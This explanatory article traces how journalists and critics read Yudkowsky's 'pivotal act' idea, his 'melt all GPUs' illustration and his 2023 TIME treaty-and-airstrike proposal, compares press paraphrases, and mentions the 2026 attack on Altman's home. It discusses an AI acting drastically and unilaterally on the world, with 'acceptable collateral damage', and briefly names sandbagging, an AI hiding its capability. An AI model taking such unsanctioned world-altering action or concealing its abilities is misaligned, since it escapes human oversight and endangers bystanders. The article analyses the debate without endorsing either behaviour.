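# How journalists, critics and policymakers have read "melt the GPUs" and other pivotal-act ideas

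## What is a pivotal act, and what was "melt the GPUs" meant to show?

In debates about AI risk, a pivotal act is a single large action that ends the danger of someone else building an AI that kills everyone. People who use the term usually imagine an AI carrying out the act for builders who control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term, and his usual example is an AI that melts every GPU on Earth. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which companies train large AI models. For some years the phrase stayed within a small circle of researchers and the online forums they read. Since 2023 journalists, critics and policymakers have also come across it, often at second hand, and have often confused it with another of Yudkowsky's proposals, a treaty against advanced AI that states would enforce, as a last resort, by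 bombing a data center.

In these debates, superintelligence means an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches humans at such tasks, and Yudkowsky expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence. Alignment is the work of making such a system pursue the goals its builders intend. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for it. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he first published in 2022, he wrote that he would accept a system that carried out one huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks humanity is not on course to get even a significant chance of any survivors.

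### Why some researchers wanted one decisive act

Yudkowsky worries about the developers who come after the first. Because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, he estimated that about two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the major developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide. Building only weak, harmless systems would not help either. He wrote that a sponge is also harmless, but it would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory, his usual example of the next developer, from ending the world six months later. He therefore thought the first developer would have to use its own system, while few others had one, to do something big enough to stop the rest. The act would also have to require an AI, since otherwise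 people could do it today, and Yudkowsky knew of no sufficient act that people could carry out unaided.

The exception in that argument, a complete worldwide stop, is close to what he asked governments for in 2023.

Several people who take the danger seriously do not accept that one act is the answer. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, offered a gentler candidate: an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Ngo thought it plausible that developers could build systems much better than people at understanding the world but much less inclined to act on it, and that these could do the research before more dangerous systems arrived. Yudkowsky replied that alignment research would be riskier work for an AI than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. Ngo called this a crux, meaning that his wider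 view depended on it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch, another researcher, wanted the change of course but objected to getting all of it from a single person, institution or AI.

A different objection appears in the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post by the forum writer Raemon. One commenter wrote that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. A defender of pivotal acts replied that rules of thumb about complex systems don't help you recognize an exception, and that AGI is new enough to be one. The commenter answered that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of defense at many points, and that only rarely does a team of heroic firefighters save it. The defender has a point about rules of thumb, but the case for a single act is weaker than the case for worry. In *AGI Ruin*,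 Yudkowsky argues for such an act on the grounds that nobody has named a weak, safe use of AI that would stop every other project, and that stopping them all takes a great deal of power. This argument barely addresses whether several measures could work together.

### The GPU example

Most readers encountered "melt all GPUs" through the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky on 5 September 2021. MIRI had set up Discord channels for debates on how hard alignment is, and it released the transcripts that November. Early on, Yudkowsky told Ngo that whoever built AGI first would have to "flip the gameboard" within three months to two years, before too many others had the same technology.

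He then said that no act strong enough to qualify lies inside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people at a given moment can propose in public and still get a serious hearing. He usually avoided the problem by naming an act of about the right strength that he would never choose: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." Nanosystems are machines on the scale of molecules. These would copy themselves, spread over the planet, find the chips and destroy them.

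Melting the GPUs is a poor plan, and Yudkowsky said so in the same message. The machines would have to work in the open world, and the AI directing them would have to get a huge number of complicated details right. It would be better to choose an act that is easier to align an AI to perform. He had one in mind and did not name it, but said it too was outside the Overton window. The GPU example let him discuss how much power a pivotal act needs, and how badly people would react to one, and still tell anyone who protested, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that."

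In the online discussion that followed, one reader asked Yudkowsky which government would back the team, since otherwise the nearest authority would presumably arrest its members and seize the AI as soon as the GPUs melted. Yudkowsky agreed that the example was "unrealistic" and wrote that he used it for that reason. If "any children get indignant" at the thought of doing something drastic to save the world, he said, he could explain why nobody would ever do this particular thing. He could not see the owners of the big AI laboratories, or their governments, knowingly going along with any deliberate pivotal act. The closest he came to a political scenario was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore.

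Other readers doubted the physics and the economics. One pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, and that chip designers could study how the tiny machines pick their targets and then disguise the next generation of chips. The reply was that a team with such technology could make further moves.

In *AGI Ruin* the example became "burn all GPUs", and Yudkowsky explained his disclaimer more fully. He called the example "a mild overestimate" of the power somebody would need to keep others from destroying the world. If it were not an overestimate, he wrote, burning the GPUs would be the right answer and he could not deny wanting it. He disowned this particular act but still claimed that some act nearly as large, and about as unwelcome, has to happen. Readers were therefore wrong to take melting the GPUs as his plan, but right to conclude that he had something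 comparably drastic in mind.

Yudkowsky also used the example to test proposals for aligning AI, though outsiders have mostly had no reason to notice this. He would ask how each proposal could align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. He thought many failed immediately, because either the system they described was too weak to do this, or it was strong enough but the method no longer made it safe.

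In his preface to the transcript, Yudkowsky asked people not to summarize it by announcing his "main idea", because he expected summaries to be a major way the dialogue spread. The term "pivotal act" spread in a somewhat similar way. Raemon, who began hearing it only in 2020, wrote that it caught on quickly once MIRI released the conversations, and thought most people had picked up its meaning from context without reading the definition.

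### The definition on Arbital, and its rewording

The definition was on Arbital, an online reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. An earlier version of the page used "pivotal" for any event, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later, and its first example was an unaligned AI taking over the universe. On 16 November 2021, just after the conversations came out, an editor checked with Yudkowsky and rewrote the page. The editor's reason was that researchers wanted a short name for ways of saving the world and kept having to use one that also covered ways of destroying it.

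Arbital's *Pivotal act* has since used the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later" and called the bad events "existential catastrophes". The new text presents this as a change AI alignment researchers had already made in their own usage. A skeptical commenter under Raemon's post suspected that this meant about half a dozen people talking in the MIRI office.

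Arbital's editors also call "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning they ask people not to stretch its definition. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, would not qualify, because neither would change the danger from AI. An AI that copied fifty human researchers into software and ran them at ten thousand times normal speed would qualify. This would not save anyone by itself, but it could give the researchers centuries to work on alignment instead of a few rushed years.

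The page also lists preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences as a potential pivotal act, "in the nice case" only temporarily and with "acceptable amounts of collateral damage". Critics who suspect that the idea allows for harm to bystanders can point to those words. Arbital classes a unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies as a borderline case. A treaty of the kind Yudkowsky later proposed would go less far, because it would leave every government in place, so it is a doubtful example of a pivotal act by Arbital's standard.

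The standard for a pivotal act is strict. In the 2021 discussion, a reader asked why anyone should wait for an AI when any human could think of launching a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth. The reply was that this would be big but not pivotal, because a generation later the factories would be back and everyone would be in the same position as before. Melting the GPUs would count only if the machines also stopped anyone from building new GPU networks, so that AI development stayed suspended until somebody chose to unlock it.

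### A builder, a treaty and a private attacker

Much of the public argument has conflated three kinds of action that differ in who does them and by what right. The first is the pivotal act as Yudkowsky described it in 2021, in which a developer uses its AI to act on the world without the world's consent. The second is the proposal in his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, that governments agree to stop AI development and then enforce the agreement. The third is violence by individuals. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, the authorities blame the suspect's radical views on the risks of AI. The Indian Express's *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* reports that the authorities also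 say he wrote of advocating "for others to kill and commit crimes".

| | Who acts | Under what authority | Against what | Who proposed or rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) An AI builder acting alone with its AI | A laboratory or small team, through an AI it has aligned | Its own | Every rival project; in the illustration, all the world's GPUs | Yudkowsky argued that some such act was necessary and disowned the GPU version; Critch objected to any single actor doing it |
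| (b) States enforcing a treaty | Governments, with their armed forces as a last resort | An agreement among the states that join | Large training runs and the data centers that host them, including those of states that stay out | Yudkowsky proposed it in TIME; commentators in the press and on the forums attacked it |
| (c) Private individuals committing violence | One person or a few | None | AI executives, staff and property | The authorities attribute such calls to the 2026 suspect; PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, two groups critical of AI, condemned the violence, according to FOX LA |

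The rows overlap in places. A laboratory backed by Singapore, for example, would belong partly to (a) and partly to (b). The authority in (b) is weaker than the word "treaty" suggests, because the airstrike Yudkowsky proposed would hit a country outside the agreement. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected at the time that Yudkowsky was proposing attacks on countries whether or not they had signed up.

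Loose usage also makes it easy to confuse (a) with (c). A human attack on a single AI laboratory might be called a pivotal act in everyday use, according to the explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?*, but it would not meet Yudkowsky's definition. He thought a pivotal act required a powerful AI, which implies that people without one could not end the danger. An attack on one laboratory would also leave all the others at work.

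### Public moments, 2021 to 2026

- **5 September 2021:** Yudkowsky gives Ngo the "melt all GPUs" example; MIRI releases the transcript in November.
- **16 November 2021:** An editor narrows Arbital's definition of "pivotal" to good outcomes.
- **June 2022:** Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin*, with "burn all GPUs" and the disclaimer.
- **June 2022:** Critch proposes a "pivotal process", which many people and institutions would share, in place of a pivotal act.
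- **29 March 2023:** TIME publishes Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt, with the line about airstrikes.
- **5 November 2023:** Mayer, in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023), complains that many people equate the term with using AGI to take over the world.
- **March 2025:** Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rival states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.
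- **September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **April 2026:** An attacker throws a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and police arrest a 20-year-old man from Texas.
- **8 July 2026:** A judge sets the date of the suspect's preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

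## How did a treaty proposal become "bomb the data centers"?

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for far too little, and TIME published his reasons the same day. He later wrote that the magazine gave him one day to write the piece so that it would still be topical. He used most of the piece to argue that anyone who builds a superhuman AI under present conditions will kill everyone on Earth. He discussed the use of force in two short paragraphs near the end, which people have argued about ever since.

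### What Yudkowsky asked governments to do

Yudkowsky started with an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big GPU clusters and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap over the years as better algorithms got more out of the same chips. They would also make "immediate multinational agreements" to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and track every GPU sold. He would have liked to exempt AIs that work only on biology and never learn to talk or plan, but he was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

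Yudkowsky then writes that if there is intelligence that "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated" and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky wrote this in the imperative and named no actor, but only states have intelligence services, treaties and air forces, and his next paragraph mentions "allied nuclear countries". The actor is a group of governments that have joined the agreement, and the target is a data center in a country that has not. The word "rogue" blurs this a little, because it usually describes someone who breaks a rule that binds them, and the agreement doesn't bind a country that hasn't joined it.

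The trigger is fairly loose. Yudkowsky gave no size for the cluster in that sentence, although he plainly meant a large one. He did not write that the allies must first warn the country, try sanctions, or have evidence that this particular cluster is about to produce something dangerous.

In the next paragraph, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should make it explicit in their diplomacy that they consider preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He added that the allied nuclear countries should announce that they are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. He did not say who would launch first, but the most natural reading is that the allies would bomb the data center with conventional weapons and the other country might retaliate with nuclear ones.

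### How the wording changed

TIME kept the article behind a paywall in some countries, which is one reason people reposted the text on forums. Many others probably learned of the proposal from summaries, which varied a lot.

The trade press reported the proposal carefully. Data Center Dynamics quoted Yudkowsky in its headline and mentioned the cap on computing power and the tracking of GPU sales before the airstrikes. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* kept the word "rogue" and the idea of a last resort. Business Insider opened its story with "shut it all down", so its readers learned of the worldwide ban first.

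The technology news site Futurism ran the headline "Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI", and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted the story as *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*. Gianluca Riccio wrote up the proposal in Italian for the website of the comedian and politician Beppe Grillo. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* turned the discussion to nuclear weapons. In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky complained that people attribute the phrase "nuking datacenters" to him.

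| Wording | Treaty | State as actor | Condition | Fair, loose or false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME: "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" | In the sentences before it | Implied by "airstrike" | "Willing", "rogue" | The original |
| Data Center Dynamics: "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers" | Implied by "rogue" | Blurred into "we" | Kept | Fair |
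| AI Magazine: airstrikes on rogue data centres "if necessary" | Implied by "rogue" | Implied | Kept | Fair |
| Futurism's headline: "Calls for Bombing Data Centers" | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Loose |
| Riccio: an expert thinks bombing data centers is the only way to stop AI | Contradicted | Dropped | Dropped | False |
| Vice's opening: "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching" | Dropped | Kept | Partly kept | False about the weapon |
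| "Nuking datacenters", as Yudkowsky reports it | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | False |

The Futurism headline left out the most. Yudkowsky had asked governments to be willing to bomb a data center if another country defied a ban. That was no more a call for a bombing than a government's promise to defend an ally by force is a call for war. But the headline is loose rather than false, because he did propose that states bomb data centers in certain circumstances, and headline writers routinely leave circumstances out.

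Further down, Futurism's writer did quote the airstrike sentence, including its condition, but cut the two sentences just before it, on multinational agreements and on tracking GPUs. Readers saw a reference to a country "outside the agreement" with little to explain the agreement beyond a mention of "future anti-AI sanctions". The writer also said, without quoting him, that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary". This is a worse distortion than the headline, because any means would include private violence, and Yudkowsky listed only actions that governments take.

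Riccio probably worked from Futurism's story or a copy of it. He named the same three signatories of the open letter in the same order (Musk, Wozniak and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang), and Yudkowsky had named none of them in TIME. If so, the claim that bombing is the *only* way to stop AI was added when someone retold a news story about Yudkowsky's article. The claim reverses his proposal, since he wanted a ban that nearly everyone would obey and airstrikes on whoever did not.

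Vice misrepresented Yudkowsky's article even though its writer quoted both paragraphs accurately and at length, including the line about multinational agreements. The headline sounds wild but is close to Yudkowsky's view, since he ranks extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war and asked governments to say so. The opening's milder-sounding claim that the world must "threaten to nuke countries" has no basis in his article. The writer seems to have confused a readiness to *suffer* a nuclear attack with a threat to launch one. Later, the writer went further and claimed that Yudkowsky thinks the great powers "should not stop short of a full nuclear exchange", where he had written of "some risk".

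### What the critics got right

"Bomb" is the ordinary word for what an airstrike does to a building, so anyone who uses it for the TIME proposal describes the physical act correctly. People would be inside or near the data center. Critics had no duty to copy Yudkowsky's more technical word, "airstrike."

A forum commenter also pointed out at the time that the bombed country might never have signed the treaty. Yudkowsky accepted the point two days after publication. He wrote that most international agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bind only their signatories, and that an alliance that announces it will strike a non-signatory is doing something "extraordinary". His precedent was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He argued that without that strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

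Readers on the forums added a second precedent, Israel's destruction of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Neither strike led to a larger war. But in both cases a country with nuclear weapons attacked one without them, so the precedents are little help in judging what would happen if the allies bombed a data center in Russia.

One forum critic objected to strikes on weak countries by imagining Uganda training an AI to find a cure for a disease that plagues its people. In this scenario, Uganda has signed nothing and threatens nobody, but foreign governments order it to stop and then bomb it. Yudkowsky's exemption for biology might cover this case, but he was ready to give up that exemption. Another reader asked whether he would bomb an American data center if China and Russia joined the agreement and the United States stayed out. The clause as he wrote it applies to any country outside the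 agreement, including the United States.

Vice's writer objected most strongly to the risk of nuclear war. If the United States or China bombed a data center in the other country, the writer argued, it would start a war, "full stop". Americans had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, and the writer could not imagine them answering an airstrike on San Antonio with anything less than their full military force. The last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia was effectively over, and the United States, Russia and China were all building or modernizing their arsenals. Yudkowsky's plan was for both the United States and China to join the treaty, and these are the two countries it most needs to keep on the same side. But if either refused, the objection would apply in full, and Yudkowsky offered no way to make them join beyond convincing them of the danger.

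How bad the clause looks depends mostly on how likely you think extinction is. Vice's writer thought Yudkowsky was "inventing a monster" and weighing it against weapons that already exist. One forum reader granted that the plan made sense for somebody as sure of doom as Yudkowsky, but put the odds below 20% and called the plan "absolutely insane" at those odds. Some of the dispute over wording was probably a disagreement about the likelihood of extinction.

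### Yudkowsky's clarifications of 30 and 31 March 2023

Yudkowsky answered on Twitter, and reposted copies of the article include his answers as addenda. On 30 March he replied to people, many of them libertarians, who had called his proposal a call for "violence". He argued that every law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail and guards shoot them if they try to escape. A treaty that works, he wrote, may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He said he had been frank about this so that honest opponents could argue that the harm was too great. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. For example, he thinks many local housing rules are wrong, but he does not endorse shooting the city councilor who enforces them. He emphasized this distinction much more in 2026.

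In the same post, he conceded that threatening such things and never having to carry them out is "not very morally distinct" from doing them. Defenders of the article who stress that he wrote "be willing to" are therefore relying on a moral difference that he himself thinks is small. That wording still matters for accuracy, because a reader who hears only "bomb data centers" will not know that he hoped nobody would have to.

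On 31 March he wrote that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign the treaty, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He thought the allies should destroy the data center even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, and he accepted the risk that the owner would carry out the threat.

He argued that countries should announce such a policy in advance. In his view, both world wars began partly because countries did not know what would make others fight. He imagined Britain, the United States and China facing a Russia that was building a large GPU cluster. If the three believed the cluster might kill everyone, they would not let Russia finish it, even if they knew for certain that Russia would answer with nuclear weapons. He thought Russia should know this beforehand. He added that the allies should be just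 as explicit if their belief turned out to be false, since avoiding a war depends on Russia knowing how they will act.

This answers the charge that he wanted to nuke anyone, but it strengthens the other charge. In TIME he had written of "some risk" of nuclear exchange, and now he was describing governments that would go ahead even if retaliation was certain. He was also too confident that his meaning had been plain. He wrote that the intended reading was "immediately obvious to any reader who hasn't seen it before", but some regulars on forums friendly to him seem to have arrived at the nuclear reading on their own. He called the policy a last resort, did not expect any government to adopt it, and expected everyone to die.

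### The nuclear remark on Bankless

A few weeks before the TIME article, Yudkowsky had already spoken on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless of using nuclear weapons to enforce an AI treaty. Co-host Ryan Sean Adams asked why everyone could not simply agree to be careful, since the world had so far avoided destroying itself with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky thought AI was a much harder problem. He wondered what "the winning world" would look like and how it could arrive at a ban that held against North Korea or a dictator who only wanted the profits. He asked how the United States and China would come to sign a treaty under which they "would both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if it built too large a computing cluster.

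He was asking in despair how to get there, and he did not recommend the treaty to anyone. But in the surviving world he imagined, two states use nuclear weapons first, over a data center. This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote on 31 March, that if he had meant first use he would have said so in words, very clearly. He had described first use that same month or shortly before, though in an imagined future and not as a proposal.

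Around 1 April he withdrew the remark, writing, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example". He said that he did not remember making it, and that he had been speaking off the cuff, trying to picture a world that had already survived rather than how to get there from the present. He also said he had considered any such policy hopeless at the time, because he had not yet seen how people would react to the podcast. He called the example easy to misunderstand.

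In late March, someone who had heard the podcast and then read about the TIME article could honestly have believed that Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes on data centers. Anyone who repeats the claim after the apology should at least mention that he took it back.

### The dispute over misquotation

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote after the attack on Altman's home. He complained that people misquote him as calling for "b*mbing datacenters" (the asterisk is his), "two words I did not utter". He blamed some accelerationists, people who want AI developed faster and oppose most limits on it, but he did not name them and allowed that others had behaved better. He wrote that when he objected, they would answer that he had pretty much said it and that the difference did not matter. His reply was "If it is worth it to you to lie about, it must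 be important."

Yudkowsky has a point when he objects to people putting "bombing datacenters" in quotation marks and attributing it to the TIME article, which doesn't contain the phrase. The misquotation also drops the information he cares about most. An airstrike needs an air force, so the original wording shows that he meant action by a state. A bombing could also be carried out by what he called "some guy with a truck bomb", who would destroy one data center while all the others kept running.

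But most of the versions that circulated in the press in 2023 were paraphrases, and a paraphrase can be careless without being a lie. Futurism's headline had no quotation marks around "bombing". Yudkowsky's answer that his phrase is clear even out of context is also inadequate. Someone who saw only those words would gather that states were enforcing a rule, but not that the target might be a country that had never accepted it, which is what many critics objected to.

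His own account of the clause has also softened. In 2023 he asked diplomats to announce the threat, but did not make the strike depend on their trying to settle the matter first. In 2026 he described the clause as saying that the allies might have to strike "if diplomacy failed". He also described the strike as protecting a ban that was already working, which makes the target sound more like a lawbreaker than a country that had stayed out of the ban.

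The later version is easier to defend. In his example, North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a data center nobody can monitor. He says the United States and China should tell it sincerely that they are terrified, and that they will destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless it shuts down. He doubts that North Korea would then use its bombs, but he would not let fear of them decide whether to strike. He also gave two reasons for having mentioned airstrikes. The treaty could not exist only on paper, as some do. And he thought that if he had left enforcement out, the same critics would have laughed at him for not realizing that somebody would have to enforce "his pretty treaty".

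He also called "nuking datacenters" a fabrication, and wrote that a conventional missile would be enough. A commenter under the essay replied by citing the Bankless remark. Another participant pointed to the apology, and the commenter edited the comment to include it.

### What happened to the GPU example

Yudkowsky did not mention melting the world's GPUs or pivotal acts in TIME, and neither did the writers at Futurism and Vice, so this coverage did not depend on those ideas. The Vice story is the stronger evidence, because its writer looked for Yudkowsky's stranger ideas. The story described Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures people who did not help to create it, and reported that Yudkowsky had banned discussion of it on his forum. Self-replicating machines that destroy every GPU on Earth would have suited the story even better, so the writer had most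 likely never heard of them.

The two ideas also conflict, because melting the GPUs takes a very powerful AI and the treaty would stop anyone from building one. In TIME, Yudkowsky scorned OpenAI's intention to have a future AI "do our AI alignment homework", which is close to the pivotal act that Ngo had suggested to him in 2021. Someone who had read only the TIME article would have thought he wanted nobody to build a very powerful AI, and would have had no reason to suspect that he had once discussed what its builders should do with it.

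The podcast is the most likely place for a listener to have mixed the two up. The conversation covered the imagined treaty, but the hosts also offered Yudkowsky "God mode" for the 2020s, and he replied that he would shut down all the GPU clusters and put the best scientists on an island to work on alignment. Listeners therefore heard about a single all-powerful actor disabling the chips and about states attacking a data center in the same conversation. But Yudkowsky was answering a question about what he would do with unlimited power, and no AI carries out the shutdown in his answer.

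In the first weeks of coverage, the airstrike clause displaced the GPU example rather than merging with it. The clause appeared in a mass-market magazine and used familiar words, while the GPU example appeared in a long transcript for specialists and required readers to accept nanotechnology. This account rests on two news stories, and some people on social media may have conflated the clause and the example from the start.

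## What did magazine profiles, books and reviews say about pivotal acts?

Reporters had hours or days to write up the TIME article in March 2023. The magazine writers who later covered Yudkowsky had more time, and one spent evenings with people who had worked for him. General readers were most likely to come across the idea of a pivotal act in these long articles.

Four such articles appeared between early 2024 and late 2025. *Robot Wars* (Lamont, 2024), a Guardian feature from February, placed Yudkowsky among people who resist new technology. *Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), published in the New Yorker in March and titled *O.K., Doomer* in print, described the Berkeley social scene around AI risk. The next two came out around the publication of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like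 current methods would kill everyone. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, appeared on 12 September, four days before the book. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), published in the New Statesman at the end of October, was the most hostile of the four.

None of the four writers used the term "pivotal act" or mentioned an AI that melts GPUs. All four mentioned strikes on data centers.

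### How far to trust the count

Four articles are too few to represent three years of journalism. Many newspapers keep their archives behind paywalls, where a general web search finds little, and publishers keep most of a book's text off the open web. The count therefore leaves out trade books such as Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), a critical account of Silicon Valley's visions of the future. Journalists can also describe the idea without naming it, for instance by writing that a company hopes to build superintelligence first and then stop everyone else. The term was probably rare in general magazines, but this sample doesn't rule out its use in newspapers.

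Marantz's silence on pivotal acts is the most telling of the four. His main subject, Katja Grace, used to work for Yudkowsky. Marantz explained the alignment problem, "timelines" and "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. At one of Grace's dinners he listened to two computer scientists debate "sandbagging", in which an AI hides how capable it is. He would probably have used "pivotal act" too if people had been saying it around him.

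Marantz came close to the idea of a pivotal act twice. Ben Goldhaber, who runs an AI safety group, told him that people who think an arms race is inevitable might understandably settle for the next best option, "Let's arm the good guys before the bad guys." The case for a pivotal act starts from the same worry but adds that the good guys must use their AI to end the race, which Goldhaber didn't say. Marantz also quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2019 that controlling dangerous technology might take unprecedented policing or global governance. Arbital's editors had called a world government with such powers a borderline pivotal act. Marantz wrote that the "doomers", his term for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, had no plan to create such a government.

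The gap exists because a pivotal act needs an aligned AI, and by 2023 Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to build one in time. TIME (2023) reported in a short profile that he had put humanity's chances of survival at 0% the year before, and then decided to spend his time telling people not to build superintelligent AI at all. He started with the Bankless podcast, where he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void". A reporter who asked him in 2024 or 2025 what he wanted would have heard about a halt. He told the Times that all he currently wanted out of life was for the world to turn back from superintelligent AI and for people not to die in the immediate future.

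The writers who told Yudkowsky's life story had less excuse for leaving out the pivotal act. Watkins divided his thinking into three stages: delight at the prospect of superhuman AI, a belief that people could align a dangerous one, and his present despair. The Times reporter gave roughly the same account. Yudkowsky developed the idea of a pivotal act between the second and third stages, when he still thought somebody might align an AI just well enough to do one thing with it. Neither writer explained what that thing was. Readers therefore learned that he had once wanted to build a powerful AI and now wanted to ban it, but not that he had spent years thinking about how to use one to stop the others.

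### What the four writers said about force

| Article | Who would strike | When | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamont, Guardian, February 2024 | Nobody named | When there is a "possible need" | "perhaps even nuclear exchange" |
| Marantz, New Yorker, March 2024 | "international authorities" | When a data center is "rogue" | Not mentioned in connection with the strikes |
| The New York Times, September 2025 | "we" | When rogue nations violate international agreements | Mentioned only as a model for controls on chips |
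| Watkins, New Statesman, October 2025 | Nobody named | No condition given | "nuclear strikes on data centres" |

Marantz and the Times reporter both linked the strikes to a body of international rules, a link that Futurism had mostly cut in 2023. Each also made the proposal sound slightly more lawful than it was, because "international authorities" and "violation" both suggest that the target had accepted the rules.

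Lamont did the opposite. He first described the article mildly, writing that Yudkowsky had "speculated" about airstrikes, but later wrote of "an assault on the world's computer farms" and a "pre-emptive blow to future AIs that Yudkowsky has called for in print". Such an assault is much closer to melting the GPUs than to anything in TIME. Lamont probably arrived at this description by condensing the proposed treaty, as Futurism's headline writer had, without knowing of the GPU example.

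Lamont also set the airstrikes beside acts of protest. One of his subjects, the former British soldier Alistair Stewart, had published a list of possible forms of resistance that included "performative vandalism of AI offices" and sabotage of computing infrastructure. Near the end, Lamont asked what gesture might define the era and offered "Letters, legislation, vandalised Ring cameras, airstrikes?" The Guardian Weekly's summary above the article described neo-luddite experts who wanted to say no to AI, "Even if that means taking up arms". Readers could easily have taken airstrikes for the most extreme option open to activists, although only governments could carry them out.

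Yudkowsky told Lamont in January 2024 that he had written the TIME article in a rush and stood by everything in it except perhaps the part about nuclear weapons. "I would pick more careful phrasing now," he said. Earlier coverage had not included this qualification, and his 2023 apology had covered only the Bankless remark.

The Times reporter was the only one of the four who gave his own opinion of the airstrike policy. In the text that DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, he wrote that he didn't think "we should bomb data centres". He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 10%, high enough to justify drastic measures against most other dangers. But he thought there was "essentially no chance" of stopping AI through treaties and tight controls on chips. The White House wanted faster progress, hundreds of millions of people used chatbots every day, and the benefits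 looked more obvious than the risks. A person can therefore take the risk fairly seriously and still reject the airstrike clause because the treaty it would enforce looks impossible.

He also asked whether Yudkowsky worried that followers might commit acts of violence or go on hunger strikes. Yudkowsky answered that humanity "seems more likely to perish of doing too little here than too much", and that it would be foolish to avoid discussing a threat to all life because someone might twist the words and do something stupid. He had a point about discussion, but the quoted reply doesn't condemn violence, even though he had distinguished quite sharply between lawful and unlawful force in 2023. The newspaper may have printed only part of what he said.

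### Did the book leave the airstrikes out?

Watkins thought the book was meant to "sane-wash" Yudkowsky for people who buy books at airports, citing as evidence that it had "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". This is misleading, because Yudkowsky never asked for nuclear strikes in TIME, and the book includes the proposal he made there.

Another hostile reviewer, who called the book's policies "basically nonsense", described them in more detail. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without monitoring by an international body, similar to the monitoring of nuclear material. They say countries must be prepared to bomb unregistered data centers even at the risk of nuclear war, "because datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons". The book kept this position from the TIME article and added the eight-GPU limit,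 which the article lacked. That limit is very low, since manufacturers commonly put eight GPUs in a single server, though a country would be unlikely to bomb one unregistered machine.

This reviewer saw the whole argument as a form of Pascal's wager, in which the stakes are so large that even a tiny probability outweighs every ordinary concern. The reviewer also complained that the authors barely mention climate change, which threatens billions of people now. The comparison with Pascal's wager doesn't suit Yudkowsky well, because he thinks the probability is enormous. He told the Times reporter there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. The objection applies better to someone who doubts most of the argument but supports the bombing policy just in case.

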